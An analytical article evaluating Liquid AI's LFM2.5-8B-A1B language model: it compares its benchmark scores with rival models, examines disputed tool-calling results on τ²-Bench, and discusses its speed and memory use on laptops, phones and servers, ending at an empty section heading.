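Liquid AI used three tests of instruction following. IFEval consists of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. IFBench is similar but uses less familiar requirements, which a model is less likely to have been trained on. Multi-IF applies the same kind of test to three-turn conversations in several languages.

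The other three tests are mathematical. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from school competitions. AIME25 and AIME26 are the 2025 and 2026 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest with 30 problems a year. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

The scores below are percentages from Liquid AI's release post. The last column is for Qwen3.5-4B, a dense model with about half as many parameters as LFM2.5-8B-A1B.

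| Test | LFM2.5-8B-A1B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 91.84 | 86.73 | 91.40 | 90.82 | 87.80 |
| IFBench | 56.47 | 58.65 | 47.25 | 51.11 | 50.38 |
| Multi-IF | 79.93 | 76.64 | 82.06 | 79.04 | 67.43 |
| MATH500 | 88.76 | 92.40 | 94.20 | 86.48 | 80.76 |
| AIME25 | 42.53 | 68.53 | 68.67 | 71.67 | 54.28 |
| AIME26 | 50.00 | 68.67 | 72.00 | 66.67 | 58.33 |

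### Instruction following

The claim holds on these figures. LFM2.5-8B-A1B comes first on IFEval and second on the other two tests, behind gpt-oss-20b on IFBench and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on Multi-IF. Its average over the three is 76.1, against 73.6 to 74.0 for the larger models. Its 0.4-point lead over Gemma on IFEval is too small to be meaningful, but the claim is only that it matches the larger models.

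It makes sense that a small model can keep up here. Keeping an answer to three paragraphs takes little stored knowledge, and a program can check the result, so RL can reward it directly. Liquid AI's published recipe for its 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model began RL with this skill.

The same property limits what the scores mean. If a user asks for a summary of a lease in three bullet points with no commas, a response that meets both requirements but gets the rent wrong would still get full marks on IFEval. Matching the larger models on these tests means that the model follows a requested format about as reliably as they do, which is useful when other software has to read its output, but it is only weak evidence about the quality of the content.

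### Competition mathematics

LFM2.5-8B-A1B does not match the three larger models on the AIME contests. Over the two contests together, it solved on average about 28 of 60 problems, while the larger models solved 41 or 42. Sixty problems is a small sample, but the gap is wide and appears in both years against all three models.

Qwen3.5-4B also did better, with about 34 of the 60, and it needs only about half the memory. This weakens any argument based on size. Size doesn't seem to be a hard limit for Liquid AI either, since its later LFM2.5-2.6B scores 51.87% on AIME25.

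LFM2.5-8B-A1B beats both Qwen models on MATH500, but the result is odd. AIME problems are harder, so a model that does much better on them should normally do at least as well on MATH500. Yet Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scores 29 points higher on AIME25 and gets 68 of the 500 easier problems wrong, compared with 56 for LFM2.5-8B-A1B. The grading software may have failed to find the final answer in some of Qwen's outputs, or some long traces may have hit a length limit. Liquid AI has not published the outputs, so outsiders can't check. LFM2.5-8B-A1B makes about twice as many mistakes on MATH500 as Gemma, whose scores show no such reversal.

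The gap on AIME25 may be larger than in the table. Liquid AI measured 68.53 for gpt-oss-20b, while Hugging Face's *Add Artificial Analysis evaluations for gpt-oss-20b* lists 89.3 on Artificial Analysis' Math Index, which covers the same kind of contest problem. OpenAI reports 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools, which make the arithmetic much easier. Developers can set how long gpt-oss-20b reasons. A lower setting in Liquid AI's runs would explain much of the difference, but the release post doesn't give the setting.

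### How far the settings matter

The most serious discrepancy is in instruction following, where the claim looked strongest. On IFBench, Artificial Analysis measured 72.4% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B with reasoning switched on, while Liquid AI gives 47.25% for that model. Liquid AI's figure for its own model, 56.47%, agrees with the 56% that Opper, a company that resells access to models, lists among its independent scores.

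If the 72.4% is right, Gemma leads on IFBench by 16 points instead of trailing by 9, and its average over the three tests rises from 73.6 to 82.0. Liquid AI's model would then match Gemma on IFEval and nearly match it on Multi-IF, but not on IFBench. Gemma's two IFBench scores may differ because Liquid AI ran it with its optional reasoning turned off, or because the two companies' software handled its output differently.

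Such details can change a score a lot. For example, if a prompt forbids commas and the testing software passes the reasoning trace to the checker along with the answer, a good answer can fail because of a comma in the trace. In a discussion on Liquid AI's Hugging Face page, people trying to reproduce the tables for LFM2.5-2.6B reported this kind of problem with Qwen3.5-4B. The model scored 86%, 61.5% or 16% on a test called IFStruct, depending only on its reasoning setting and on how the software separated the trace from the answer. Liquid AI had published a score of 36.25%, and the people testing the model asked the company for its exact settings.

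Liquid AI also reported lower scores for a rival model, Qwen3.5-4B, in its August post on LFM2.5-2.6B than in its May table. The model's score fell from 67.43% to 55.67% on Multi-IF and from 54.28% to 49.33% on AIME25. The Multi-IF drop of nearly 12 points is more than twice the spread between the four leading models on that test. On AIME25, Qwen3.5-4B is ahead of the 8B model with either score.

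A company knows the best settings for its own model but has to guess, or follow brief documentation, for everyone else's, so even in good faith its errors tend to favour its own model. Close results such as those on Multi-IF deserve little weight until someone runs all the models in one documented setup. Differences in setup are much less likely to explain a gap as wide as the one on AIME.

### Independent scores

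Opper's figures appear to come from Artificial Analysis, since they include that company's Intelligence Index and the tests behind it. Design for Online's *OpenAI* (2026) and Design for Online's *LiquidAI* repeat Artificial Analysis' results for gpt-oss-20b and for Liquid AI's October 2025 model. Together with Artificial Analysis' page on Gemma, they allow a comparison on tests that Liquid AI left out of its release post (all figures in percent):

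| Test | LFM2-8B-A1B | LFM2.5-8B-A1B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 34.4 | 51 | 68.8 | 79.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.9 | 7 | 9.8 | 19.3 |
| Long-context reasoning | not given | 0 | not given | 65.7 |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with four options each. After a correction for lucky guesses, LFM2.5-8B-A1B scored about 35%, far up from about 13% for Liquid AI's previous model but still well below gpt-oss-20b at 58% and Gemma at 72%.

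Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields. Liquid AI's model and gpt-oss-20b both score so low on it that the difference between them matters little.

The zero for long-context reasoning is probably not a fair measurement. Artificial Analysis tests this with questions about sets of documents that run to around 100,000 tokens, but it lists a context window of only 33,000 tokens for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, about a quarter of what the model supports. If that was the limit in the test, the documents didn't fit, and no model could have answered. The short window could also have lowered other scores by a few points, by cutting off the longest reasoning traces. Even the full window would leave little room after 100,000 tokens of documents, at most 28,000 tokens for the trace and the answer. So there is no good evidence on whether the model can reason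 over long documents as well as Gemma does.

### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also gives the model an overall index score, but scores are comparable only within one version of the index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did not change, but its score fell from 48 in Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) to about 24 in April 2026 and 9 on a later version, because the company kept making the index harder.

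Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI* gives LFM2.5-8B-A1B a score of 8 on version 4.1. On the same version, Artificial Analysis' *Comparación de modelos de IA pequeños con pesos abiertos (4B-40B)* gives 26 to Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 32 to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 37 to the dense Qwen3.6-27B. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B vs gpt-oss-20b* gives gpt-oss-20b a score of 15 on version 4.1.1. That score should be comparable with the others, because both versions use the same nine tests and Qwen3.6-27B's score differs by only one point between them.

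The score of 8 is an estimate, close to Opper's figure of 7.2. An error of a point or two wouldn't close the gap, since even the weakest of these larger models scores nearly twice as high.

This rules out the claim, as reported in the press, that the model is on par without qualification with models of 20 billion parameters or more. It counts less against Liquid AI's claim in the model card, which covers only instruction following and agentic tasks. Version 4.1 of the index includes programming, specialist science and factual recall, where Liquid AI either advises against using the model or doesn't claim parity. The index has no test of pure instruction following, such as IFBench.

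### The gain over the previous model

Liquid AI's comparison with LFM2-8B-A1B is better supported. The new model gained 12 points on IFEval, 30 on IFBench, 21 on Multi-IF, 14 on MATH500 and 23 on AIME25. The independent IFBench scores, 26.3% for the old model and 56% for the new one, almost exactly match Liquid AI's 26.00% and 56.47%.

But some of the gain probably comes just from reasoning before answering, which the October 2025 model didn't do. A contest problem may need twenty steps of algebra, and a model that has to start its answer immediately has little room to work through them.

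Models with a switch for reasoning give a rough idea of how much it raises scores. On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, reasoning raises Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 24 to 32 and Gemma 4 31B from 22 to 29, but Qwen3.5-9B only from 20 to 21. The benefit evidently varies widely between models, and the index combines different kinds of tests, so it is a poor guide to the gain in mathematics. LFM2.5-8B-A1B has no such switch, so outsiders can't compare its scores with and without reasoning. Reasoning also makes users wait longer because the model produces more tokens. In its April tests, Artificial Analysis counted 39 million output tokens for Gemma 4 31B with reasoning and 7.1 million without.

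### Which size should count?

By total parameters, Liquid AI's model is up against rivals 2.5 to 3.7 times as large, and a tie would be impressive. By active parameters the ratio is smaller, at 2.2 to 2.5. Developers sometimes estimate the dense equivalent of an MoE with a rule of thumb:

equivalent dense size ≈ √(total parameters × active parameters).

This gives about 3.5 billion for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, 8.7 billion for gpt-oss-20b and 10 billion for each of the other two. The rule has little theory behind it, but it suggests comparing Liquid AI's model with a good dense model of about 4 billion parameters. Liquid AI's model scores higher than Qwen3.5-4B on all three instruction tests and MATH500 and lower on both AIME contests, roughly as one would expect from two models of equal strength with different training.

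Memory and time matter more than either count when choosing a model. The gpt-oss-20b download is 12.8 GB in its native format, three times the size of LFM2.5-8B-A1B at four bits. That is too large for a phone or laptop with 8 GB of memory.

LFM2.5-8B-A1B is not the strongest choice for general use among models that need a similar amount of memory. Qwen3.5-9B has 9.7 billion parameters and needs about 4.9 GB at four bits, only 0.7 GB more than Liquid AI's model. It scores 21 on the index, compared with an estimated 8 for LFM2.5-8B-A1B on the same version.

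LFM2.5-8B-A1B's advantage is speed. Qwen3.5-9B is dense, so it needs about six times as much arithmetic per token. The total wait also depends on how many tokens a model generates. In Artificial Analysis' April tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B generated 100 million tokens with about 3 billion active parameters, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B generated 73 million with 3.8 billion. Multiplying tokens by active parameters shows that Gemma needed slightly less computation overall, although it needed more per token.

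Liquid AI has published no token counts for the tests in its release post. LFM2.5-8B-A1B does about a third as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3.5-4B, so it would lose that advantage if its traces were three times as long as Qwen's.

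## How well does it use tools?

LFM2.5-8B-A1B can handle simple tool calls, but its results on longer tasks are uneven, and one is disputed. Liquid AI reports that the model solves 88% of the Telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark, but an independent figure is 16%. On the Retail tasks, Liquid AI reports 40%, well below the scores of all three models with 20 billion or more parameters.

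### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant what is on the calendar for 12 June. In the format that Liquid AI's *Tool Use* describes, the system prompt, which is the text the software places before the conversation, lists the available tools in JSON. The entry for a calendar tool could be:

`{"name": "list_events", "description": "Lists events on a date", "parameters": {"type": "object", "properties": {"date": {"type": "string"}}, "required": ["date"]}}`

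The model first writes its reasoning trace. It then writes a special token that opens a tool call, the call itself in the style of the programming language Python, and another special token that closes it. The call is:

`[list_events(date="2026-06-12")]`

The software running the model finds the two special tokens, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, in a message labelled as coming from a tool:

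`[{"start": "14:00", "title": "Dentist"}]`

The model reads this and tells the user about a dentist's appointment at 2 p.m. If it needs more information, it writes another call instead, and the cycle repeats until it answers in plain text.

Most programs expect tool calls in the JSON structure that OpenAI's interface uses, so a parser has to translate the model's Python-style calls. llama.cpp does this only if the developer switches on the model's own template, and older versions fall back to a generic parser, according to Liquid AI's *Function Calling*. In vLLM, a program for servers, the developer has to select the right parser when starting the model, as vLLM's *LFM2.5 350M* explains for a smaller model with the same format. If the parser misses a call, the user sees a line of code and no function runs, even if the model wrote the call correctly. Developers can also ask the model to write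 its calls in JSON. Liquid AI's newer LFM3 models replace the Python style with a format closer to that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

### What the tests measure

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from researchers at the University of California, mostly checks the function calls themselves. In a simple item, the model gets a request and some function descriptions, and a program compares its call with the accepted function and argument values. In some items, no function fits and the model should make no call. Version 3 added conversations with several turns, in which the program also checks the state of simulated systems, such as a folder of files. Version 4 added web searches and tasks in which the model must store facts and retrieve them later.

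τ²-Bench, from the software company Sierra, tests whole conversations. One language model plays a customer with a problem, and the model under test plays the service agent, with a set of tools and a rulebook. The score depends on the final state of the simulated world. A polite agent that cancels the wrong order fails the task.

In Retail, customers want to return, exchange or cancel things they have bought, and only the agent can change the orders. It may have to identify the customer, find the order, check the rules and get the customer's consent before it acts. In Telecom, the customer has tools too. If mobile data isn't working, the agent can look up the account, but only the customer can turn off flight mode. The agent therefore has to give clear instructions and ask what happened. It succeeds if the data connection works at the end.

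### Liquid AI's scores

These are the percentages that Liquid AI published in its release post:

| Test | LFM2.5-8B-A1B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | 64.79 | 62.52 | 68.87 | 73.39 | 71.06 |
| BFCL v4 | 49.73 | 49.88 | 55.87 | 50.53 | 54.01 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 88.07 | 57.24 | 42.11 | 21.93 | 87.72 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 39.82 | 53.51 | 55.26 | 56.14 | 71.93 |

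Liquid AI's claim to be competitive with larger models on agentic tasks depends on its Telecom score. LFM2.5-8B-A1B averages 60.6 across all four tests, ahead of the three larger models, which average 50.5 to 55.8. Without Telecom, it averages 51.4 and they average 55.3 to 60.0.

On BFCL, LFM2.5-8B-A1B is about level with gpt-oss-20b and behind Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It compares less favorably with Qwen3.5-4B, which has about half as many parameters. Qwen3.5-4B practically ties it on Telecom and scores higher on the other three tests, including by 32 points on Retail.

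A second table in the release post, which compares LFM2.5-8B-A1B with its predecessor, lists slightly lower BFCL scores for the new model, 64.36 instead of 64.79 on version 3 and 48.50 instead of 49.73 on version 4. The model card contains the same mismatch. Liquid AI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from two separate runs. The model ranks the same among the five with either pair of scores.

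BFCL scores also depend heavily on how the tester runs each model. When Liquid AI retested some rivals for its August post on LFM2.5-2.6B, the version 4 score of Google's Gemma-4-E4B rose from 33.92 to 46.39, while Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 54.01 to 50.56. The later figure would reduce Qwen3.5-4B's lead over the 8B model to less than a point. In the same post, the much smaller LFM2.5-2.6B scored 56.88, which is also higher than the 8B model's score.

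LFM2.5-8B-A1B scores much higher than LFM2-8B-A1B on all four tests. The older model scored 45.07 on BFCL v3, 25.52 on BFCL v4, 7.02 on Retail and 13.60 on Telecom. It was close to useless as a service agent, so even 40% on Retail is a big improvement.

### Why is Telecom so much higher than Retail?

The 48-point gap between Telecom and Retail is too large to be explained by chance. The scores match 502 and 227 successes out of 570 attempts, which would be five runs of 114 tasks each. In a typical run, then, the model solved about 100 of the 114 Telecom tasks but only about 45 of the 114 Retail tasks.

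Mistakes may matter more in Retail than in Telecom. In Retail, the agent usually has to get every detail of an order right, and one wrong item number can make it fail the task. Small differences in reliability therefore add up. If a task takes ten steps and every step has to be right, a success rate of 40% corresponds to about 91% per step, and 55% to about 94%. Telecom is closer to following a troubleshooting guide, and the agent can often recover from a useless suggestion by trying the next one.

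Telecom doesn't seem to be simply easier than Retail, because two of the four other models do worse on it. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scores 34 points lower on Telecom, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B scores 13 points lower. The other two do better on Telecom, but gpt-oss-20b scores only 4 points higher and Qwen3.5-4B only 16.

Training on similar tasks is a better explanation. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the 114 Telecom tasks were sampled from 2,285 that a program generated. A developer could train on the other 2,171, or on tasks from a similar generator, without using any test task. RL suits such tasks because a program can check the final state and give the reward. This would teach the model a real skill, but a narrower one than general tool use.

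Liquid AI has not said whether it trained on tasks like these, only that mid-training included tool use and records of long agent tasks.

Telecom no longer distinguishes well between good agents. The top three scores in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* are all about 99%, and one is from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model of moderate size. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced Telecom in its index with τ³-Banking, a harder test from the same family in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents before it can act. Small models that can guide a customer through a phone problem still fail nearly all of these banking tasks. Liquid AI has published no τ³-Banking score for the 8B model, but LFM2.5-2.6B scored 5.67%, and its four rivals, which have up to 9.7 billion parameters, scored between 3% and 5.5%.

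### 88% or 16%?

Opper, which resells access to models, lists a score of 16% for LFM2.5-8B-A1B on τ²-Bench Telecom. Opper's page on a model from the Korean company Naver, *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)*, credits Artificial Analysis for Opper's benchmark data, so the 16% almost certainly comes from there too. At that score, LFM2.5-8B-A1B would solve about 18 of the 114 tasks instead of 100.

According to its published method, Artificial Analysis runs all 114 tasks three times and averages the results. That makes 342 attempts, so bad luck can't explain the low score. Qwen3 235B, a large Alibaba model with reasoning turned off, simulates the customer. Each attempt can last at most 100 steps, and only the final state counts.

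It is also unlikely that someone mixed up the two Liquid AI models. Opper's other scores for the new model are far above the old one's, and Opper's IFBench score, which only requires the model to write text, matches Liquid AI's own. The two sources differ by 72 points when the model has to call functions.

Opper also lists 5% on Terminal-Bench Hard, where models work in a computer's command line on tasks such as modernising an old COBOL program or adapting the game *Doom* to an unusual processor. Artificial Analysis used 44 tasks with three attempts each, so LFM2.5-8B-A1B succeeded in six or seven of 132 attempts. This doesn't conflict with Liquid AI's claims, because the company published no score on this test and advises against using the model for heavy programming. Naver's 32-billion-parameter model scored only 12%, although it scored 87% on Telecom.

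Liquid AI does not appear to have commented on the 16% figure.

### The tool-calling fix

The most likely explanation is that the software failed to recognise the model's tool calls. This did happen to some users. After the release, Liquid AI added a warning to the model card that it had updated the tokenizer "to fix tool-calling issues in llama.cpp". It told people with older copies to download the tokenizer files again, and it reconverted the GGUF files that llama.cpp uses.

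Users who didn't yet have the fix could easily blame the model. On Liquid AI's Hugging Face page, ClaudioItaly complained that it didn't know how to run tools and called it "a disaster of a model". Someone replied that llama.cpp and LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, now parsed the calls correctly, and that ClaudioItaly might need to download the file again. In another discussion there, pcomte reported that the model switched between plain text, formatted text and code blocks for no clear reason. Someone suggested using the latest chat template, the file that arranges messages and tools into a single prompt.

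Artificial Analysis switched to τ³-Banking in June, so it probably tested LFM2.5-8B-A1B within a few weeks of its release on 28 May, when faulty files were still in use.

A score of 16% is also plausible for an agent whose tool calls never work. In Telecom, the customer can fix some problems alone, so an agent that can only talk may still succeed by telling them which setting to switch, whereas in Retail it could never change an order.

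This argument has a gap, however, because Liquid AI describes the problem as one with llama.cpp, and Artificial Analysis hasn't said which software it used for this model. Artificial Analysis tests hundreds of models, so it may well have used vLLM or a similar server program. These can fail in the same way if the tester picks the wrong parser, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

### Other possible causes

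The model's small context window may have contributed. Artificial Analysis lists it as 33,000 tokens, and the rulebook, the tool descriptions and the whole conversation have to fit into it. If the model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each reply and the software keeps all of it, the reasoning for 20 replies takes up 30,000 tokens. Many templates delete old reasoning, and with those the window would rarely fill up.

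Scores can depend heavily on which model plays the simulated customer. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 65.1% on Telecom when GPT-4.1 played the customer and 92.3% when GPT-5.1 did, though the scores of two other models in the same comparison changed by less than 4 points. Liquid AI hasn't said which model played its customers, so this could account for part of the gap, but a change of 72 points would be extraordinary.

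Sampling settings are a weaker candidate. Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends something else, while Liquid AI recommends low temperatures to keep a call's arguments well formed. Its recommendations were confusing at first. krampenschiesser pointed out in *Small readme change needed for run parameters* that the documentation gave a temperature of 0.1 and a "top-k" of 50, while the model card gave 0.2 and a "top_p" of 80. A top-p of 80 is impossible because top-p is a probability and can't exceed 1, and the card now has "top_k" there. Wrong settings could cause some malformed calls, but they didn't lower the IFBench score.

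Training aimed at Telecom would explain why the model does so much better there than on Retail, but it doesn't easily explain the dispute. Artificial Analysis used the same kind of tasks, so a model trained for them should have done well in its test too, unless it had learned to work only with one setup, such as one simulated customer or one exact wording of the tools.

### How to settle it

Anyone with a suitable graphics card could test these explanations, first by running the 114 tasks with the updated files and the correct parser and saving the model's raw output. If the parser was at fault in the earlier test, the score should be far above 16%. Switching the parser off should then lower the score again, and the saved output should contain valid calls that the software ignored.

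If the score stays low with a working parser, the tester can change the context window, the simulated customer and the temperature one at a time. A context window that is too short would mainly cause failures in long conversations. With a difficult simulated customer, the phone would remain unrepaired even though the model's tool calls were correct.

The tester could find out how general the skill is by renaming the tools and rewording the rulebook without changing what either does. A model that had learned this benchmark's patterns would lose many points, while a person who understands the job would hardly notice the changes.

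Until Liquid AI publishes its transcripts or names the customer model, neither 88% nor 16% is a safe estimate of how LFM2.5-8B-A1B would do in a real support job. The Retail score of 40% is a better guide, partly because a company would be unlikely to choose it for advertising.

### Trials outside the benchmarks

The most useful independent trial so far is from NobodyWho, which makes software for running models locally. In June 2026 it ran the repaired files through its own suite of 14 tool-calling tests. According to NobodyWho's *LFM2.5 8B A1B GGUF*, the model passed eight tests at 16 bits per parameter, eight at 8 bits, and only four at about 4 bits. The company calls the model's tool calling "unreliable".

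The calls the model wrote were in the correct format. In the tests it failed, it answered in prose instead of making a call. This happened with functions that take complicated arguments, such as lists inside lists. An example is a seating planner that takes `[ ["Ann", "Ben"], ["Cem"] ]`, whereas the calendar tool above needs only a date. Using Liquid AI's recommended sampling settings made no difference.

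Fourteen tests are very few, and they seem to focus on unusual arguments, so the pass rate for everyday tools may be much higher. The drop from eight to four could also be partly chance. It still matters because people who run the model on a phone will nearly always use a four-bit version, and Liquid AI doesn't say that it ran its benchmarks at four bits. A developer can reduce the risk by giving each tool a few simple arguments, for instance by replacing the seating planner with a function that seats one guest at a time.

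Long series of tool calls may cause a different problem. A user of the smaller LFM2.5-2.6B reports in the discussion *The biggest problem with this model* that about half of its tool calls ended in stray special tokens. After five or more rounds, the model tended to write another call instead of its final answer, even when it no longer had any tools. Nobody seems to have reported this for the 8B model, which uses the same call format.

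Liquid AI demonstrates LFM2.5-8B-A1B's tool use with LocalCowork, an open-source desktop assistant. The model chooses from 67 tools on 13 MCP servers (programs that offer tools through a common standard), and everything runs on one laptop without an internet service. The company first showed LocalCowork in March with LFM2-24B-A2B, a model almost three times as large. It says choosing a tool is now faster and "noticeably more reliable", with each choice taking well under a second.

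The speed is believable on a fast laptop. Liquid AI measured 253 tokens per second on Apple's M5 Max chip, so the model could write a short reasoning trace and a tool call, about 250 tokens in all, in about a second. At 30 tokens per second on a phone, the same output would take more than eight seconds.

Liquid AI published no success rate for LocalCowork with the new model, so the claim about reliability is only the company's impression. LocalCowork's 67 tools also go against the company's own advice in *Function Calling*, which recommends three to eight well-described tools and says these work far better than 30 vague ones. At 100 tokens each, the 67 descriptions would take up 6,700 tokens of the prompt, although the software has to process them only once per conversation if it caches them.

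LocalCowork's assistant waits for the user to confirm each action before running it. This suits a model with this record, because the user can stop a call that has the wrong tool or file name. Confirmation doesn't help when the model answers from memory when it should have called a tool, which is the failure NobodyWho found.

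## How fast is it, and how much memory does it need?

LFM2.5-8B-A1B generates about 150 to 250 tokens per second on a fast laptop and 20 to 50 or more on a phone. At about four bits per parameter, it needs 5 to 6 GB of memory. It is fast for its size because it uses only a fifth of its parameters for each token. On a phone, though, the user may wait a minute for the reasoning trace to finish, and the model can take many minutes to process a long document.

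### Writing speed

Liquid AI reports 253 tokens per second on Apple's M5 Max, 146 on AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and about 30 on a phone, apparently all with llama.cpp. Memory use stayed under 6 GB on the two laptop chips. The company doesn't name the phone or give the number format. An eight-bit version takes about 9 GB, so the laptops must have run a roughly four-bit version.

Smith and colleagues tested their version of the old model with the larger token table, which should run as fast as the new model. Running in llama.cpp in a four-bit format, it generated 188 tokens per second on an M4 Max's GPU, 171 on the same chip's CPU, and 48 on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5.

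Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports that the model took 5.7 seconds on an iPhone 17 Pro to read a prompt of 1,024 tokens and write 256. Because that time includes reading the prompt, the model wrote at least 45 tokens per second. The test is only partly independent, because Liquid AI developed and ran the speed test, while Artificial Analysis checked the method and measured the quality of the answers. According to Liquid AI's *Pipette at a Glance*, the verified results so far all come from the company's own devices.

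Outsiders using other software or older hardware have measured lower speeds. JNK333, a user on Liquid AI's Hugging Face page, got 20 tokens per second on the CPU of a Galaxy S24 Ultra. Developers at the Core AI model zoo got about 32 on an iPhone 17 Pro and 140 on an M4 Max. visible-cx got 48 to 53 on a Mac with an M2 Pro.

The last column shows how long each device would need for a reasoning trace of 2,000 tokens:

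| Device | Software | Bits per parameter | Tokens per second | 2,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Max | llama.cpp | about 4 | 253 | 8 s |
| M4 Max, graphics processor | llama.cpp | about 4 | 188 | 11 s |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | llama.cpp | about 4 | 146 | 14 s |
| M4 Max | Core AI | 8 | 140 | 14 s |
| M2 Pro | Core AI | 8 | about 50 | 40 s |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 phone | llama.cpp | about 4 | 48 | 42 s |
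| iPhone 17 Pro | llama.cpp | 4 or fewer | at least 45 | at most 44 s |
| iPhone 17 Pro | Core AI | 4 | 32 | 63 s |
| Liquid AI's unnamed phone | llama.cpp | not given | about 30 | 67 s |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra, CPU | not given | not given | 20 | 100 s |

### Memory bandwidth or computing power?

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory, limits how fast the model writes a reasoning trace for someone using a laptop or phone. Liquid AI has given two different accounts of what limits speed. Smith and colleagues write that memory bandwidth is the limit when a model writes for a single user, but the release post says that MoE models generally run in "compute-bound" settings, where the limit is the processor's arithmetic speed.

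At each step, the chip fetches parameters from memory and calculates with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines the speed:

time per step ≈ the larger of (data fetched ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ computing speed).

Suppose a laptop can fetch 200 GB and perform 10 trillion operations per second. To write one token at 4.5 bits per parameter, it has to fetch about 0.95 GB, which takes 4.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, takes only 0.3 milliseconds. The processor is idle most of the time, so a faster one wouldn't help.

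Reading a prompt is different because the chip can process many tokens together. A batch of 512 tokens needs nearly all the experts, so the laptop fetches the whole model, about 4.8 GB, in 24 milliseconds. But it uses each parameter for many tokens, so the arithmetic takes about 145 milliseconds, and a faster processor would help a lot.

Smith and colleagues' measurements on the M4 Max, whose CPU and graphics processor share the same memory, fit this explanation. The graphics processor read prompts six times as fast as the CPU, at 2,778 tokens per second against 450, but generated text only 10% faster.

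Having few active parameters helps in both cases, because the chip doesn't have to fetch the idle experts' parameters or calculate with them. A dense model with the same total number of parameters could write at most 42 tokens per second on the example laptop, instead of 211. On the iPhone 17 Pro, the dense Qwen3.5-9B took more than 25 seconds to finish the test that LFM2.5-8B-A1B finished in 5.7 seconds.

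The actual gain is often smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Liquid AI's dense LFM2.5-2.6B has about one and a half times as many active parameters as the 8B model. Liquid AI reports that the dense model generates 220 tokens per second on the M5 Max, 113 on the Ryzen and 30 on a phone. The 8B model is therefore 15% faster on the M5 Max, 29% faster on the Ryzen and no faster on the phone. Some of the time evidently goes to work other than fetching parameters. bkideas reports in *LFM2.5 8B A1B MLX nvfp4* that a four-bit version of the 8B model takes about 65% less memory than the 16-bit one. If speed depended only on fetching parameters, the four-bit version would generate text 2.9 times as fast, but it is only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

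The expected speed advantage of an MoE model can disappear when it processes a prompt. In the *LFM2 Technical Report*, LFM2-8B-A1B processed prompts at 85 tokens per second on the CPU of a Galaxy S25, while the dense LFM2-2.6B reached 143. The MoE model generated text faster, at 48.6 tokens per second against 33.8. Liquid AI blamed the software and said MoE models could still become much faster on CPUs.

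### Many users at once

Liquid AI's "compute-bound" description fits a busy server much better. The company tested the model on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, using the server program SGLang and 16 bits per parameter. Each request had 1,024 input tokens and up to 256 output tokens. The test kept a fixed number of requests running, replacing each one as it finished. Liquid AI divided total output by elapsed time and averaged three runs for each number of requests. At high load the model reached 18,500 output tokens per second, or 1.6 billion a day.

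All the requests share that total. With 500 running at once, each user would get 37 tokens per second, less than the M2 Pro gives a single user. The chip also processes at least four input tokens for every output token. If it processed them without reusing earlier work, it performed about 270 trillion operations per second, more than a quarter of Nvidia's rated peak for this number format. Serving one user on the M5 Max takes less than one trillion operations per second.

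When serving more than one user but fewer than hundreds, an MoE gains less from processing requests together than a dense model does. A dense model answering four requests together fetches its parameters once for all four. In LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the tokens from the four requests usually need different experts. A single token needs four experts per layer. If the router picked experts at random, two tokens would together need 7.5 per layer on average, and four tokens would need 13.2.

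With the old model's parameter counts, this predicts that total output rises by a factor of 1.3 with two simultaneous requests and 1.6 with four. oMLX's *LFM2-8B-A1B-3bit*, a community test on a 16 GB M4 Mac, reports 1.29 and 1.39. Four agents running side by side on a laptop should therefore each write at about a third of the speed of one running alone.

### How much the software matters

A model's speed can vary severalfold on the same chip. On the M4 Max, the Core AI version's speed rose from 39 to 140 tokens per second. On the iPhone 17 Pro, llama.cpp was at least 40% faster than Core AI.

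Software probably matters more for models with few active parameters, because overhead takes up a larger share of each step. Wccftech's *Apple's New CoreAI Engine Barely Edges Out Its Own MLX Framework* describes a test of Apple's Core AI and MLX frameworks on an M4 Mac. Core AI generated text 2.47 times as fast as MLX with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it was barely faster, as expected if memory bandwidth limited both.

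Faster software can also change the model's answers. visible-cx tried a new way of reading prompts that should have been about 6.5 times as fast. It was only 1.17 times as fast, and 3 of 10 answers changed, including one that now contained an invented name. All ten were still in the correct format, so checking only the format would have missed the problem.

### The wait for an answer

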